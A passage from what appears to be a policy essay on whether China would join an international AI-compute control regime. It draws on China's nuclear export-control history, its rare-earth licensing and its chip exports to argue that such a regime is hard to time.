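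The second half of the catch-up reading is weaker. A country that doesn't need a regime to get chips may still want one to keep its own chips from others. China already had nuclear weapons and a reactor industry when it joined the nuclear export-control groups, and it built an elaborate licensing system for rare earths because it dominates the supply. If Huawei's chips became good enough to matter to foreign armies, China might well want common rules on who could buy them. Signs of this would include China requiring licences to export AI chips or showing interest in agreeing on control lists with other suppliers.

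Since 2025, China's conduct on chips has fitted the first half of the catch-up reading better than the discrimination reading. Its nuclear history fits the discrimination reading fairly well, but China already had nuclear weapons when it joined the nuclear regimes. Both records are consistent with a government that accepts equal rules once it has what the rules would restrict. That makes a compute regime hard to time, because while the United States is far ahead, it has the least reason to share control and China has the least reason to accept limits. An agreement might become easier as the gap closes, but by then inspectors would have to monitor Chinese chip factories as well as a handful of foreign ones.
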